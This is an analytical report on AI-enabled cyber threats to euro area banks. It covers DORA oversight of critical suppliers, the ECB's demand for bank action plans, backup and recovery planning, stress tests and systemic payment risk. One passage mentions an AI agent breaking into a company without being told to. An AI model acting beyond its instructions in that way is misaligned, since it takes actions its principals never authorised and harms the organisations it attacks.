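A blanket ban on Chinese models would be easy for examiners to check, but it would treat a downloaded model that drafts internal memos the same as an online service that receives customers' bank statements. It would also push banks towards the few large American suppliers that regulators already worry about. A more sensible rule would forbid sending customer data to the developer and keep downloaded models away from payments and security software, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage.

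### European banks and American developers

European banks have a similar problem with American companies. The Financial Stability Board named 13 model developers as examples in its report, and only one, France's Mistral, was European. The list doesn't measure market share, but it suggests there are few European alternatives.

This dependence can leave banks without access to a model even when no government has banned it. Euro area banks lacked access to Mythos in May because Anthropic had not chosen them among its first users. If Washington restricted exports of a model, a European bank would have little recourse, whatever the terms of its contract.

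EU authorities identified external dependencies as a key vulnerability of the financial system in their autumn 2026 risk update, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). Downloading model weights would protect European banks if a supplier suddenly cut off access, but many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Banks would also still lack the strongest restricted models, which matter most for cyber defence.

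### How the EU and UK oversee critical suppliers

Bank supervisors could traditionally oversee suppliers only through the banks. DORA imposes duties on banks, but it also lets EU authorities oversee the most important technology suppliers directly.

To choose critical technology providers, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets began with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They notified the companies they considered critical and let them object. On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19, which TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes as cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms firms and financial technology specialists. The list includes European arms of Amazon Web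 Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

Each company has a lead overseer, which can assess its risk management, security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors (Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025)). The overseer mainly issues recommendations, but it can fine a company that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the service, though this is hard to do when hundreds of banks need the same cloud provider.

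The authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each listed company, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. An American cloud provider may sign contracts through a subsidiary in Dublin while engineers in Seattle decide how the system works. Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reported doubts about how much control the authorities would have over such providers, even with some EU subsidiaries on the list.

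In the UK the Treasury chooses the companies, generally on the regulators' recommendation (Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Parliament created the power in 2023, but the first four designations, of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle companies, took effect only on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority set and enforce resilience rules for these companies (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). The rules cover only the services on which the financial system depends.

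Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are on both and sell AI models through their clouds, so those models may receive some indirect oversight. But checking that Google's data centres can survive a power cut would not show whether a new version of its model still reads payslips correctly.

This may soon change in the EU. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that DORA oversight was likely to extend to dedicated AI developers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also described this as a signal from a conference, so it is not a decision. Designation depends partly on how critical a service is to banks, so a developer whose model screens payments at ten large banks might be more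 likely to qualify than one whose model drafts emails at every bank in Europe.

Direct oversight of AI developers would let officials ask them how they protect banks' data and how much notice they give before retiring a model. This would help banks, because few of them have enough bargaining power to get good answers alone. But oversight would not oblige an American developer to sell its strongest model in Europe.

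### Slow patching by technology companies

Banks also depend on suppliers to repair software flaws. If criminals have a working exploit one day after a flaw becomes known and the supplier takes 30 days to issue a patch, the bank is exposed for at least 29 days, even if it installs the patch within minutes. Until then, the bank can disconnect the software or block some traffic to it, but those measures may interrupt services. When the flaw is in a cloud provider's own systems, the bank can't install the patch itself and may never learn how long the repair took.

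Against this background, Clancy reported on 3 December a call for action on large technology companies' patching and a warning that financial firms face an AI cyber crisis. European authorities were also told to find "quick and dirty" answers. The call doesn't establish how slow those companies are. A useful first step would be to make them report how long they take to deliver a patch after learning of a serious flaw. Overseers could already ask the companies on the DORA list for this, since they can examine how those companies manage security.

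A fixed deadline for every patch would be riskier, because suppliers might skip tests to meet it and cause another failure like CrowdStrike's in 2024. Authorities could reserve the shortest deadlines for flaws that criminals are already exploiting, and require suppliers to tell banks how to protect themselves until the patch is ready.

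## The ECB's demand for action plans and the EU law behind it

The ECB has far more power over banks than over the technology companies they buy from, so it has responded to AI-assisted attacks mainly by pressing the banks. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every significant institution and asked for a plan to strengthen the bank's defences. The plans were due by 31 October.

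The letter followed two months of warnings. In May, the ECB met banks to discuss the threat, around the time Elderson said that lacking access to Mythos was no excuse for inaction. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, reported on 29 May that the ECB was urging banks to make repairs faster, while US regulators had set no formal expectations. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience* covers a later speech in which Elderson argued more broadly that technological disruption and geopolitical fragmentation were both putting pressure on financial infrastructure. The ECB also pointed to Europe's reliance on outside providers of technology, energy and financial services. Unlike these warnings, the July letter required banks to respond.

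### What Buch wrote about AI

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the banks that new AI models can find software flaws and write working exploits "at unprecedented speed". She called this a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". She wrote that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks and does not create entirely new ones.

What Mythos did in the spring supports the first claim well. The second is a reasonable forecast, since cheaper models have tended to catch up with the leading ones within months. Buch named no AI model, which makes it harder for a bank to argue that the danger will pass if one developer keeps its product away from criminals.

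Her third claim matters most for the law. If the risks are old ones arriving faster, the existing rules on technology risk already cover them, and the ECB only has to insist that banks apply those rules properly. The claim fits most of the evidence, including the South Korean thefts, where the attacker used weaknesses that testers had known about for decades. It fits less well with an agent that breaks into a company without being told to, though even then the bank would need much the same defences.

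An annex to the letter lists 13 pieces of guidance, including documents from cyber agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nothing from a US banking regulator. The letter contains no test results and does not describe an attack on a bank.

### What banks should do first

Buch divided the work into short-term measures and slower structural ones. Banks should start with systems outsiders can reach from the internet, such as login pages and remote connections to suppliers, and then move on to cloud and on-premises systems. That order makes sense because most outside attackers must get through an exposed system before they can reach anything else. But Buch warned that attacks can also begin inside a bank, for example with an employee's stolen login.

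Faster patching is another early priority, because exploits now arrive sooner. The letter treats it partly as a staffing problem. Suppose a bank's engineers can test and install 400 patches a month, and its suppliers issue 400. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they issue 600 instead, the backlog grows by 200 a month. After a year, the bank has 2,400 patches waiting, which is six months' work. Buch therefore asked boards to check whether their banks have enough money, staff and tools, and asked banks to require faster fixes in their supplier contracts.

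She also wanted banks to monitor logs and network traffic more closely, and encouraged them to use AI for defence if they first assess the risks and keep people in charge of it. The letter is mainly about attackers' AI, with much less on the agents that banks use for their own business.

The structural measures are based on the assumption that some attackers will get in. A bank can divide its network into sections, so that an attacker who breaks into the staff canteen's ordering system can't reach the payments system. It can also replace old software, or add extra controls around software it can't replace. Buch also asked banks to practise crisis management and recovery regularly, and to share information about threats with each other.

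Buch also suggested that banks could consider whether their appetite for risk still suits the new conditions, including in their "origination policies", the rules by which they decide whom to lend to. She didn't elaborate, but a lender might ask whether a company could still repay its loan after a cyberattack had closed its factory for a month.

### What a plan has to contain

Each plan must set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who is responsible and when the work will be finished. It should build on the bank's existing cyber strategy and cover urgent and structural work. The annex lists specific actions under six headings "for consideration", so a bank can choose different ones if it can defend its choice.

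"We will improve our patching" would fail this test. A better entry might commit the head of infrastructure to cutting the time for patching internet-facing servers from 30 days to five by March 2027, with six more engineers and €2 million. The supervisor could then check in April whether the target was met and, if it wasn't, ask the head of infrastructure why.

MLex's *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31* (2026) notes that each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the EU and national officials who supervise it. The team discusses the plan with the bank and follows its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans to find common problems and has promised to share its conclusions with the banks. For example, the comparison could show a team that its bank's two-year timetable for replacing an old system is unusually slow because similar banks expect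 to take nine months.

To make room for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also said it might adjust inspections and postpone some fixes requested in earlier reviews if they had little to do with the letter's priorities. This is sensible, since the people who fill in the questionnaire would often otherwise be improving the defences. But supervisors have to judge the plans without new questionnaire answers, relying more on older data and on what the banks tell them.

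### Why the letter reaches American banks

The letter went to 110 banks, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It also went to the European units of four large American groups, because ECB supervision depends on where a bank is licensed, not who owns it. An American group that wants to offer a full range of banking services across the EU usually sets up a subsidiary there. Many set one up or expanded an existing one when Brexit meant they could no longer serve European customers freely from London. If the subsidiary is large enough, the ECB supervises it directly.

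The ECB has authority over a New York bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt but not over the parent, even though the parent may manage the subsidiary's computers from New Jersey. DORA treats a group's own technology company as a supplier, so the subsidiary must have a contract with it and monitor its work. Supervisors can therefore ask the chief executive in Frankfurt to prove that the engineers in New Jersey install patches quickly enough. The ECB can't give those engineers orders, but if they won't cooperate, it can hold the subsidiary responsible for relying on them.

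### The DORA duties behind the demand

DORA has applied since January 2025. As an EU regulation, it binds banks directly, without each country having to pass its own version. Buch wrote that its requirements "remain highly relevant and valid" and asked for the plans "in line with" them. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) likewise describes the ECB as using DORA to draw attention to cyber resilience.

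Most of the letter's measures have a clear counterpart in DORA or the detailed standards that go with it, though the letter doesn't match each measure to a particular duty.

| What Buch asked for | Timing | Related duty under DORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and protect systems exposed to the internet | Short term | Keep an up-to-date list of technology and know which parts support critical services |
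| Patch faster and in larger volumes | Short term | Scan for flaws and set deadlines for installing patches |
| Watch logs and network traffic more closely | Short term | Detect unusual activity promptly |
| Review budgets, training and suppliers | Short term | The board is responsible for technology risk, and the bank for what its suppliers do |
| Divide up networks and deal with old systems | Longer term | Be able to cut off parts of the network, and assess old systems at least once a year |
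| Practise response and recovery | Longer term | Keep and test continuity plans |
| Share information about threats | Longer term | None, as DORA permits sharing but doesn't require it |

The ECB had good reason to rely on existing duties, because it has little power to write new ones. Even the technical detail comes largely from the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and markets. If Buch had ordered every bank to patch within five days, banks could have argued that she was making law.

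She didn't need to, because DORA's duties leave room for interpretation. For example, the standards require a bank to scan the systems behind its critical services every week, but they let the bank set its own deadline for installing patches. A 30-day deadline might have been adequate in 2025. Now that exploits arrive sooner, the ECB can conclude that the same deadline no longer controls the risk, even though the law hasn't changed.

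Banks could fairly complain that this makes the law hard to predict. A bank that passed its last inspection may fail the next one with the same controls, and it can't look up how many days its supervisors would allow for installing an urgent patch. But a fixed deadline would go out of date as attackers improved, and some banks would do no more than meet it. When the ECB shares its comparison of the plans, it could ease the problem by showing how quickly the better banks expect to install urgent patches.

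### What the ECB can do about a weak plan

The letter sets out what the ECB expects and is not a binding decision, although the law firm A&O Shearman called it a "material escalation of supervisory expectations". Its legal status matters mainly if a bank wants to contest it. A bank can ask for a review of a binding decision and challenge it in the EU's courts, but it would struggle to challenge a letter that formally orders nothing.

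If a plan is poor, the supervisory team would normally start by asking the bank to improve it. It could also send inspectors, or give the bank a worse score in the ECB's annual review, which may lead to a higher capital requirement. Capital is the bank's own funds, which absorb its losses. Holding more would help a bank survive the cost of an attack, and the prospect of a higher requirement gives managers a reason to act, but extra capital doesn't fix security flaws in the bank's software.

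The ECB can also issue a binding decision that orders specific improvements by a set date. EU law lets it step in without waiting for a loss or even a breach of DORA, if a bank's arrangements don't ensure sound management of its risks or there is evidence that the bank is likely to break the rules within 12 months. American examiners may soon have less freedom to step in than the ECB if the OCC and the FDIC adopt their narrower definition of unsafe practices. In serious cases the ECB can restrict a bank's business or remove its managers.

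The ECB can also fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaching EU rules that apply directly to banks. If a bank ignores a binding decision, the ECB can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

The ECB's work on climate risk shows how slowly enforcement can move. The ECB published its expectations in 2020, later set deadlines, and then issued binding decisions to banks that fell behind. In November 2025 it fined the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 for failing to assess its climate risks properly in time. The fine was tiny for a bank of that size and came five years after the expectations. If the ECB moved at the same pace on cyber defences, attackers would have years to exploit a reluctant bank's weaknesses. Its strongest short-term tool is probably the supervisory team, which can return every few weeks to ask why a promised repair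 is late.

### What is known about the plans

The ESRB also published its warning about AI and systemic cyber risk on the day of the ECB's letter, and the European Supervisory Authorities followed with a joint statement in August. Their involvement matters because the letter went only to large euro area banks, while DORA also covers smaller banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies throughout the EU. Criminals may turn to these firms if they find the large banks better protected.

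On 9 November, nine days after the deadline, Buch discussed the state of the banks with the euro area's finance ministers. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for that meeting, said the ECB was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices with the industry. This does not show whether the plans were good.

The plans are confidential, but the ECB could publish aggregate figures without helping attackers, such as how many banks had to rewrite their plans or how much faster the typical bank expects to patch its exposed systems. The plans only state what banks intend to do, and those with the most ambitious dates may be the least realistic. Supervisors will have better evidence in 2027, when they can compare the plans with what banks have done.

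### The 2026 review and its 92% figure

On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review, in which supervisors assess each bank's business, management, capital and risks. It covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). Of these, 92%, or about 99 banks, had cyber or technology deficiencies.

A weakness in one area seems to be enough to put a bank among the 92%. *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), an article on the Italian financial site Finanza.com, reports that the deficiencies concerned digital security, outside suppliers or the controls on technology systems. A bank with an incomplete list of its suppliers could therefore count the same as one that runs its payments on software that is no longer maintained. The figure shows that such weaknesses are common, but not how many of them would let an attacker in.

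AI probably had very little to do with the finding, although Walker's headline set it beside the words "as AI threats loom". The three kinds of deficiency are ordinary ones that would exist without language models. The ECB bases these reviews largely on banks' positions at the end of the previous year, several months before Anthropic released Mythos. The 2025 review had already identified technology and other operational risks as a weak area, with problems in cybersecurity, outsourcing and continuity, according to Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*.

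AI makes these old deficiencies more dangerous because attackers can use it to find them faster. Buch made this argument in July when she told banks to deal "without delay" with open findings from earlier inspections and from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. Some banks had therefore known about their weaknesses for two years or more, and a lack of information can't fully explain why they hadn't fixed them.

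Despite these findings, the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements for 2027 would stay broadly stable. This is understandable, since capital has to cover all of a bank's risks and the ECB considers the sector financially sound. But a bank that gets a poor technology score year after year without consequences has little reason to fix the problems quickly.

Finanza.com reports that the ECB wants banks to invest adequately and continuously in security over several years. The 92% figure will be a poor measure of whether this works, because a bank could fix nine out of ten weaknesses and still be counted, and supervisors who look harder because of AI may find problems they used to miss. The share of serious flaws that banks repair within their own deadlines would be more informative.

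### Whether smaller banks can afford the defences

One objection is that good defences cost too much for a small bank, because many of the costs are fixed. Keeping one security analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays. If each costs €100,000 a year, the bill is €500,000, which is 10% of the profit of a bank that earns €5 million and 0.01% for one that earns €5 billion. A small bank must also compete with larger ones for scarce engineers, and may be the last to get the best AI models.

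The letter avoids much of this problem because it went only to significant institutions, most of which have more than €30 billion in assets. DORA also applies to the nearly 2,000 smaller euro area banks, but it lets firms meet most of its requirements in proportion to their size, complexity and risk, so a local savings bank doesn't need the same tests as Deutsche Bank.

Proportionality lowers the cost of compliance, but it doesn't reduce the threat of attack. An AI agent that scans the internet for a particular flaw will try a village bank as readily as a global one, since an extra attempt takes almost no effort. Small banks used to have some protection because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, and automated attacks remove it. Lower requirements may be fair to a small bank and still leave its customers exposed.

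Some of the most useful measures are cheap. The basic controls in Buch's annex include requiring a second proof of identity at login, switching off forgotten systems and limiting what each account can reach, none of which needs a frontier model. The South Korean thefts suggest that such basics can make a large difference. The review also shows that money isn't the only obstacle, since almost all the banks with deficiencies were large and could afford to hire specialists.

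Round-the-clock monitoring and replacing old software will remain expensive, so small banks have good reason to share the cost. Germany's savings banks already do this through a common technology company, and its cooperative banks use another. If 300 banks split the €500,000 for analysts, each pays less than €1,700 a year. A larger shared team would cost more, but could still be far better than any that one of those banks could afford alone. But a flaw in the shared system could affect hundreds of banks at once, so supervisors would have to examine the company that runs it much more strictly than any one of the banks it serves.

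## How banks would recover from a major cyberattack

Attackers will sometimes get past even good defences, and a bank must then restore its services before customers run short of money. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* and Buch's July letter both start from the assumption that disruptions will sometimes stop firms from providing their services.

AI strengthens the case for preparing to recover, because faster patching alone won't keep every attacker out. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) said that widespread, simultaneous incidents could put existing resilience frameworks under substantial pressure, and that there was no fully effective way to mitigate this risk. This helps explain why European supervisors are pressing for better recovery plans, as Anand and colleagues reported. But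 recovery can't reverse a theft of data, so even perfect backups would not have helped the victims of the South Korean thefts.

### From isolation to reconnection

If a bank finds that an intruder has altered customers' balances, it first isolates the affected systems so that the damage can't spread. But cutting every connection also stops the bank's own payments, as Mackinnon and Benjamin of the Bank of England warned in a letter to firms, *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). They suggested that firms explore keeping a reduced connection for emergencies, because manual workarounds may fail once a firm has disconnected.

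Investigators then search the logs for the earliest trace of the intruder to find out when the break-in happened. This can take days, because a careful intruder deletes evidence, and each new clue may push the date back. Any backup made after the break-in might contain altered balances or a hidden program that lets the intruder return, so the bank looks for the newest backup it can trust and checks it on an isolated network.

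Next, the bank wipes its computers and reinstalls everything on them. Computer Weekly describes how a company can do this in a staging network with restricted internet access, using a "golden image", a master copy of the software that the response team has certified as clean. The bank also has to close the flaw that let the intruder in and replace stolen passwords, or it may have to repeat the whole process.

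The restored accounts will be out of date, so the bank reconciles them with the records of payment systems, card networks and other banks. Every payment it makes during the disruption adds to this work. To limit this work, some firms in the Bank of England's 2024 test chose to process nothing, even though the delay could have hurt their customers and the wider market.

Finally, the bank has to persuade others that it is safe to reconnect. They may want an outside expert to confirm this, and firms in the 2024 test acknowledged that getting confirmation could take longer than regulators' limits on disruption allow. A bank could therefore repair its systems on time and still be unable to send payments.

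### Recovery targets and separate backups

Banks set two recovery targets for each service. The recovery time objective is how long the service may be down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the bank can accept losing, measured in time. If the first is two hours and the second is four, the bank must restore the service within two hours and lose no more than the last four hours of data from before the outage.

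Many banks keep a second data centre that copies every change within seconds. It works well after a fire or a power cut, but it copies an attacker's changes just as quickly. *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, a paper from the London clearing house LCH, notes that firms typically designed their recovery systems for physical and other non-cyber outages.

An attacker who steals an administrator's login may be able to delete every backup on the same network, leaving the bank with nothing to restore. Backups therefore need separate logins and, ideally, storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period. IBM's *What is cyber recovery?* recommends keeping copies on devices with no physical connection to the internet. However, disconnected copies tend to be older and slower to restore.

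### A hypothetical recovery

Suppose a bank handles 2 million transactions a day and backs up its accounts every 4 hours. If a disk fails, the bank loses at most 4 hours of records, or about 333,000 transactions. Now suppose it discovers an intruder who got in 10 days ago. The bank has made 60 backups since then and can't be sure that any of them are clean. The last backup known to be clean is 10 days old and is missing about 20 million transactions.

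| Situation | Transactions missing from the backup |
| --- | --- |
| A disk fails and there is no intruder | Up to 333,000 |
| An intruder got in 10 days ago | 20 million |
| The same, but the bank backs up every hour | 20 million |
| The same, but the bank finds the intruder after 2 days | 4 million |
| The same, but the bank can show that its account data was intact until yesterday | 2 million |

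Banks would gain a great deal from finding the intruder sooner and very little from backing up more often. The scenario in the last row is possible because intruders often explore a network for days before they change anything. The bank could reinstall its software from clean originals and load yesterday's account data, if comparisons with outside records showed that nobody had tampered with it.

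Suppose the bank copies each transaction, as it happens, to a separate store that its main systems can add to but not edit. It would still have to reapply 20 million transactions to the 10-day-old balances, but a computer could do it. At ten times the bank's normal processing speed, this would take a day, or about 27 hours if new transactions kept arriving.

Without those records, the bank would have to collect data from card networks, payment systems and other banks, which might not show transfers between two of its own customers. If it could match 99% of the transactions automatically, staff would still have to resolve the other 200,000 by hand. At five minutes each, that would take 200 people about 12 seven-hour days. If the bank's own records left only 0.1% unresolved, the same staff could finish in little more than a day. Staff would also have to look for any fraudulent payments by the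 intruder, because the separate store would have recorded those too.

A very fast attack could make one part of recovery easier. If an attacker does all the damage within minutes of getting in and hasn't reached the backups, the last clean backup is at most four hours old. But the bank would have much less time to isolate its systems. AI could also help a more patient attacker find and corrupt the backups before doing other damage.

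### What the UK, EU and US require

UK banks must identify their important business services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. They must also map the people and systems behind each service, test whether they can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and write a self-assessment for their boards. Since March 2025 they have had to show that they can stay within their tolerances. If the bank in the example had set a limit of 24 hours for payments, it would exceed that limit even with separate transaction records, unless it could make urgent payments another way.

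The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. It accepts that restoring a service quickly can sometimes do more harm than good. A bank might then give customers overdrafts, for example, so that they can still shop. Without this flexibility, the deadline could tempt a bank to reconnect its systems while the intruder is still inside. The consultancy Protiviti similarly argues in *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* that a rapid but unsafe recovery could hurt customers and even financial stability.

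In October 2025 the UK regulators described the practices of well-prepared firms in the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025). According to *Bolstering resilience*, Aslam's (2025) summary for the accountancy firm MHA, these firms keep unalterable backups, practise rebuilding systems from scratch and restore the most critical data first. Many also have a third site, separate enough that an attacker is very unlikely to compromise it along with the main systems. The examples come mostly from large, complex firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication*, 2025), so a small bank may not be able to copy them all.

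DORA is more specific about backups. A bank must set a recovery time and a recovery point for each function, test its backup procedures periodically and keep spare computing capacity. If it restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. It must then check and reconcile the data. DORA's standards generally let a bank choose how many hours of downtime and lost data it will accept, though Linklaters calls them prescriptive.

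The US has no single equivalent of either regime. Examiners rely on general safety standards and on guidance. Under a 2003 guidance paper, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, firms with a large role in critical markets should aim to recover within four hours. Guidance from 2020 encourages the largest banks to set their own tolerance for disruption. American banks created Sheltered Harbor, a voluntary scheme in which members store a protected copy of customers' account data every night in a common format. The copy would survive if an attacker deleted the bank's other backups, but it could contain balances the attacker had altered.

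UK regulators also require the most important firms to let testers attack their live systems, under a programme called CBEST. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that these tests continue to find gaps in basic defences. The tests are good at showing whether an attacker could get in and whether anyone would notice, but they reveal much less about how long the bank would take to recover.

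### UK guidance on frontier AI

In May 2026 the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, manage their suppliers and consider automated defences.

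The UK authorities briefly advised that firms should be able to recover quickly and should read the practices published the previous October. They said their statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. They set no deadline and did not ask for a plan, so UK banks had more freedom than the euro area banks that had to send the ECB their action plans.

In June the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group that works with the authorities, told firms that they might have to fix flaws in days, or sometimes hours, instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). In September the Financial Conduct Authority reported on how several firms were using frontier AI in their cyber defences. Its main advice was that a model's ability to find flaws is of little use unless the firm can understand the results and act on them,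 according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

Relying on the October 2025 practices is reasonable up to a point, although they came out six months before Mythos. A backup that cannot be altered is as useful against a fast attacker as a slow one. The decision to disconnect is a bigger problem, because a bank that needs three executives on a call before it can isolate a system may lose the system before they have all joined.

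### What stress tests have found

The ECB (2024) tested 109 banks against an imagined attack that had defeated every preventive measure and badly damaged the databases of their core systems. All answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out a real recovery test and prove it had worked. The ECB mostly judged the other 81 on their plans. It concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It did not publish how many banks could recover within their own targets, which would have been the most useful result.

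The test seems to have made banks spend more on cybersecurity. In *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues used confidential ECB data to identify banks that had invested less in cybersecurity than their size and risks would predict. After the test became publicly known in March 2023, these banks increased their investment by about 81% relative to the others. The increase was concentrated among banks that supervisors examined most closely, even though a poor result had no direct effect on capital requirements and the ECB named no banks. The test may not explain the whole increase, because DORA was about to take effect and gave the same banks another reason to invest. Higher spending also doesn't show that a bank can recover faster.

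The Bank of England's 2024 test was voluntary and looked at the system as a whole. Firms worked through an attack that corrupted data on settlement, the step at which money and securities change hands. Most did not have a mature understanding of the Financial Policy Committee's limit on disruption. Some thought that rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from handling the most important payments first. The Financial Conduct Authority has since said that prioritising important payments is unlikely to break the rules, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived is more likely to.

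Other exercises have covered wider disruption. SIMEX 24, a UK exercise, simulated an infrastructure failure that forced the whole financial sector to shut down and restart (Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024)). In 2025 Danish authorities and 11 institutions worked through an extreme technology incident in securities trading (Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience*). That November, the American trade association SIFMA ran an exercise that combined a hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure and an attack by a state through an unknown software flaw (Mondo Visione's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026)). The Bank of England's current test covers the loss of a cloud provider and other suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027 (Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress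 Test (CORST)*).

None of these published scenarios has AI agents attacking several banks at once at machine speed. The ECB tested every bank against the same simulated attack but assessed each one separately, so the test could not show whether there would be enough outside specialists if all 109 needed help in the same week. An earlier SIFMA exercise came closer. Its simulated ransomware hit a very large American bank and then similar banks in Asia and the UK, according to Finextra's *Global banks model doomsday ransomware scenario*. Authorities keep many details of their tests confidential, so they may have privately tested an AI attack on several banks at once.

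Baudino (2026) explains in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* that these tests run over an extended period, which gives firms time to work through their plans and find weaknesses. This helps firms improve their plans, but it also means the tests reveal little about what people would do with ten minutes to decide. Buch's letter suggested that banks hold exercises on high-speed, high-volume attacks. An unannounced, timed drill would partly fill the gap.

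### Whether duplicate systems are worth the cost

A bank pays for a duplicate system every year and may never need it. The UK government's *The Value of Resilience* (2026) includes estimates by the consultancy KPMG of the annual cost of ransomware to financial firms.

| Firm's annual revenue | Average loss | Loss in a middling year | Loss in a 1-in-100 year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under £1 billion | £1.5 million | £0 | £35 million |
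| £1 billion to £10 billion | £9.8 million | £0 | £232 million |
| £10 billion to £100 billion | £22.3 million | £0 | £466 million |

Suppose a duplicate system costs a firm in the largest group £15 million a year and halves its ransomware losses. It would save about £11 million in an average year, which is less than it costs, but £233 million in a 1-in-100 year. A board that looks only at the average will reject the system, and that decision will seem right in most years.

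This sum probably undervalues the system, for two reasons. First, KPMG drew on incidents from 2008 to 2025, before Mythos. If AI doubled the average loss, the saving would rise to about £22 million, enough to justify buying the system on the average loss alone. Second, the estimates cover only firms' own losses, so they leave out much of the harm to customers and other banks. Abidi and colleagues argue that banks tend to underinvest in cybersecurity because others get part of the benefit, which is a good argument for requiring some protection by law.

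The government report also claims that resilient firms grow faster and earn more, but this is a weaker argument for spending on recovery. It acknowledges that successful firms may simply have more money to spend on resilience. Much of the evidence comes from Accenture, which sells advice on the subject.

A full duplicate isn't always the best protection, because if it runs the same software as the main system, the same flaw can bring down both. A smaller stand-in that runs different software and handles only critical payments could be cheaper and harder to disable in the same attack. If 5% of the example bank's transactions were critical, the stand-in would handle 100,000 a day instead of 2 million. The bank would have to decide beforehand which payments are critical, keep the stand-in patched, and switch to it often enough that staff know how to use it.

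## How AI failures could spread through the financial system

Banks rely on payments from one another, so a bank that can't make its critical payments can cause trouble at others. Such links create systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms disrupts the whole financial system. Regulators worry that AI could add to this risk in three ways. Attackers could stop payments at a large bank or at a supplier that many banks share. Trading agents that run on similar models could all sell at once. Agents that manage customers' money could withdraw it faster than a bank can raise cash.

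Computer failures at banks have already disrupted other firms, so there is some precedent for concerns about attacks. Concerns about trading and withdrawals are mostly forecasts, because few traders or depositors yet let an AI agent move money on its own.

### When a bank stops paying

Suppose attackers lock a large bank's payment system at 10 a.m. Other banks keep sending it €1 billion an hour, but it can't send anything back. By 2 p.m. those banks are €4 billion short. One of them had planned to use its share of that money to pay its customers' suppliers, so it has to draw on its reserves, borrow or delay the payments. If it delays them, the bank due to receive them runs short too.

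The other banks can protect themselves by stopping payments to the attacked bank, but then its customers don't receive their wages. Customers of healthy banks may start to wonder whether the same attacker is inside their own bank, particularly if the banks use the same software. If enough of them withdraw their money, a healthy bank can fail, because it has lent out most of its deposits. An attack on a shared supplier is worse, because it can stop several banks at once.

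Parts of this scenario have happened. In November 1985 a software fault prevented the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers. The bank still had to pay for incoming bonds, so it borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve. In November 2023 ransomware hit the American brokerage unit of the Chinese bank ICBC. The unit couldn't settle its trades and briefly owed another bank about $9 billion, until ICBC provided the money. In both cases another institution had enough money to cover the shortfall, and no run on other banks followed.

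The last step, from stopped payments to a general loss of confidence, is therefore an inference. Much of AI's role in it is also inferred, because the attacker in the South Korean thefts took data but did not stop payments.

### The European warning about frontier models

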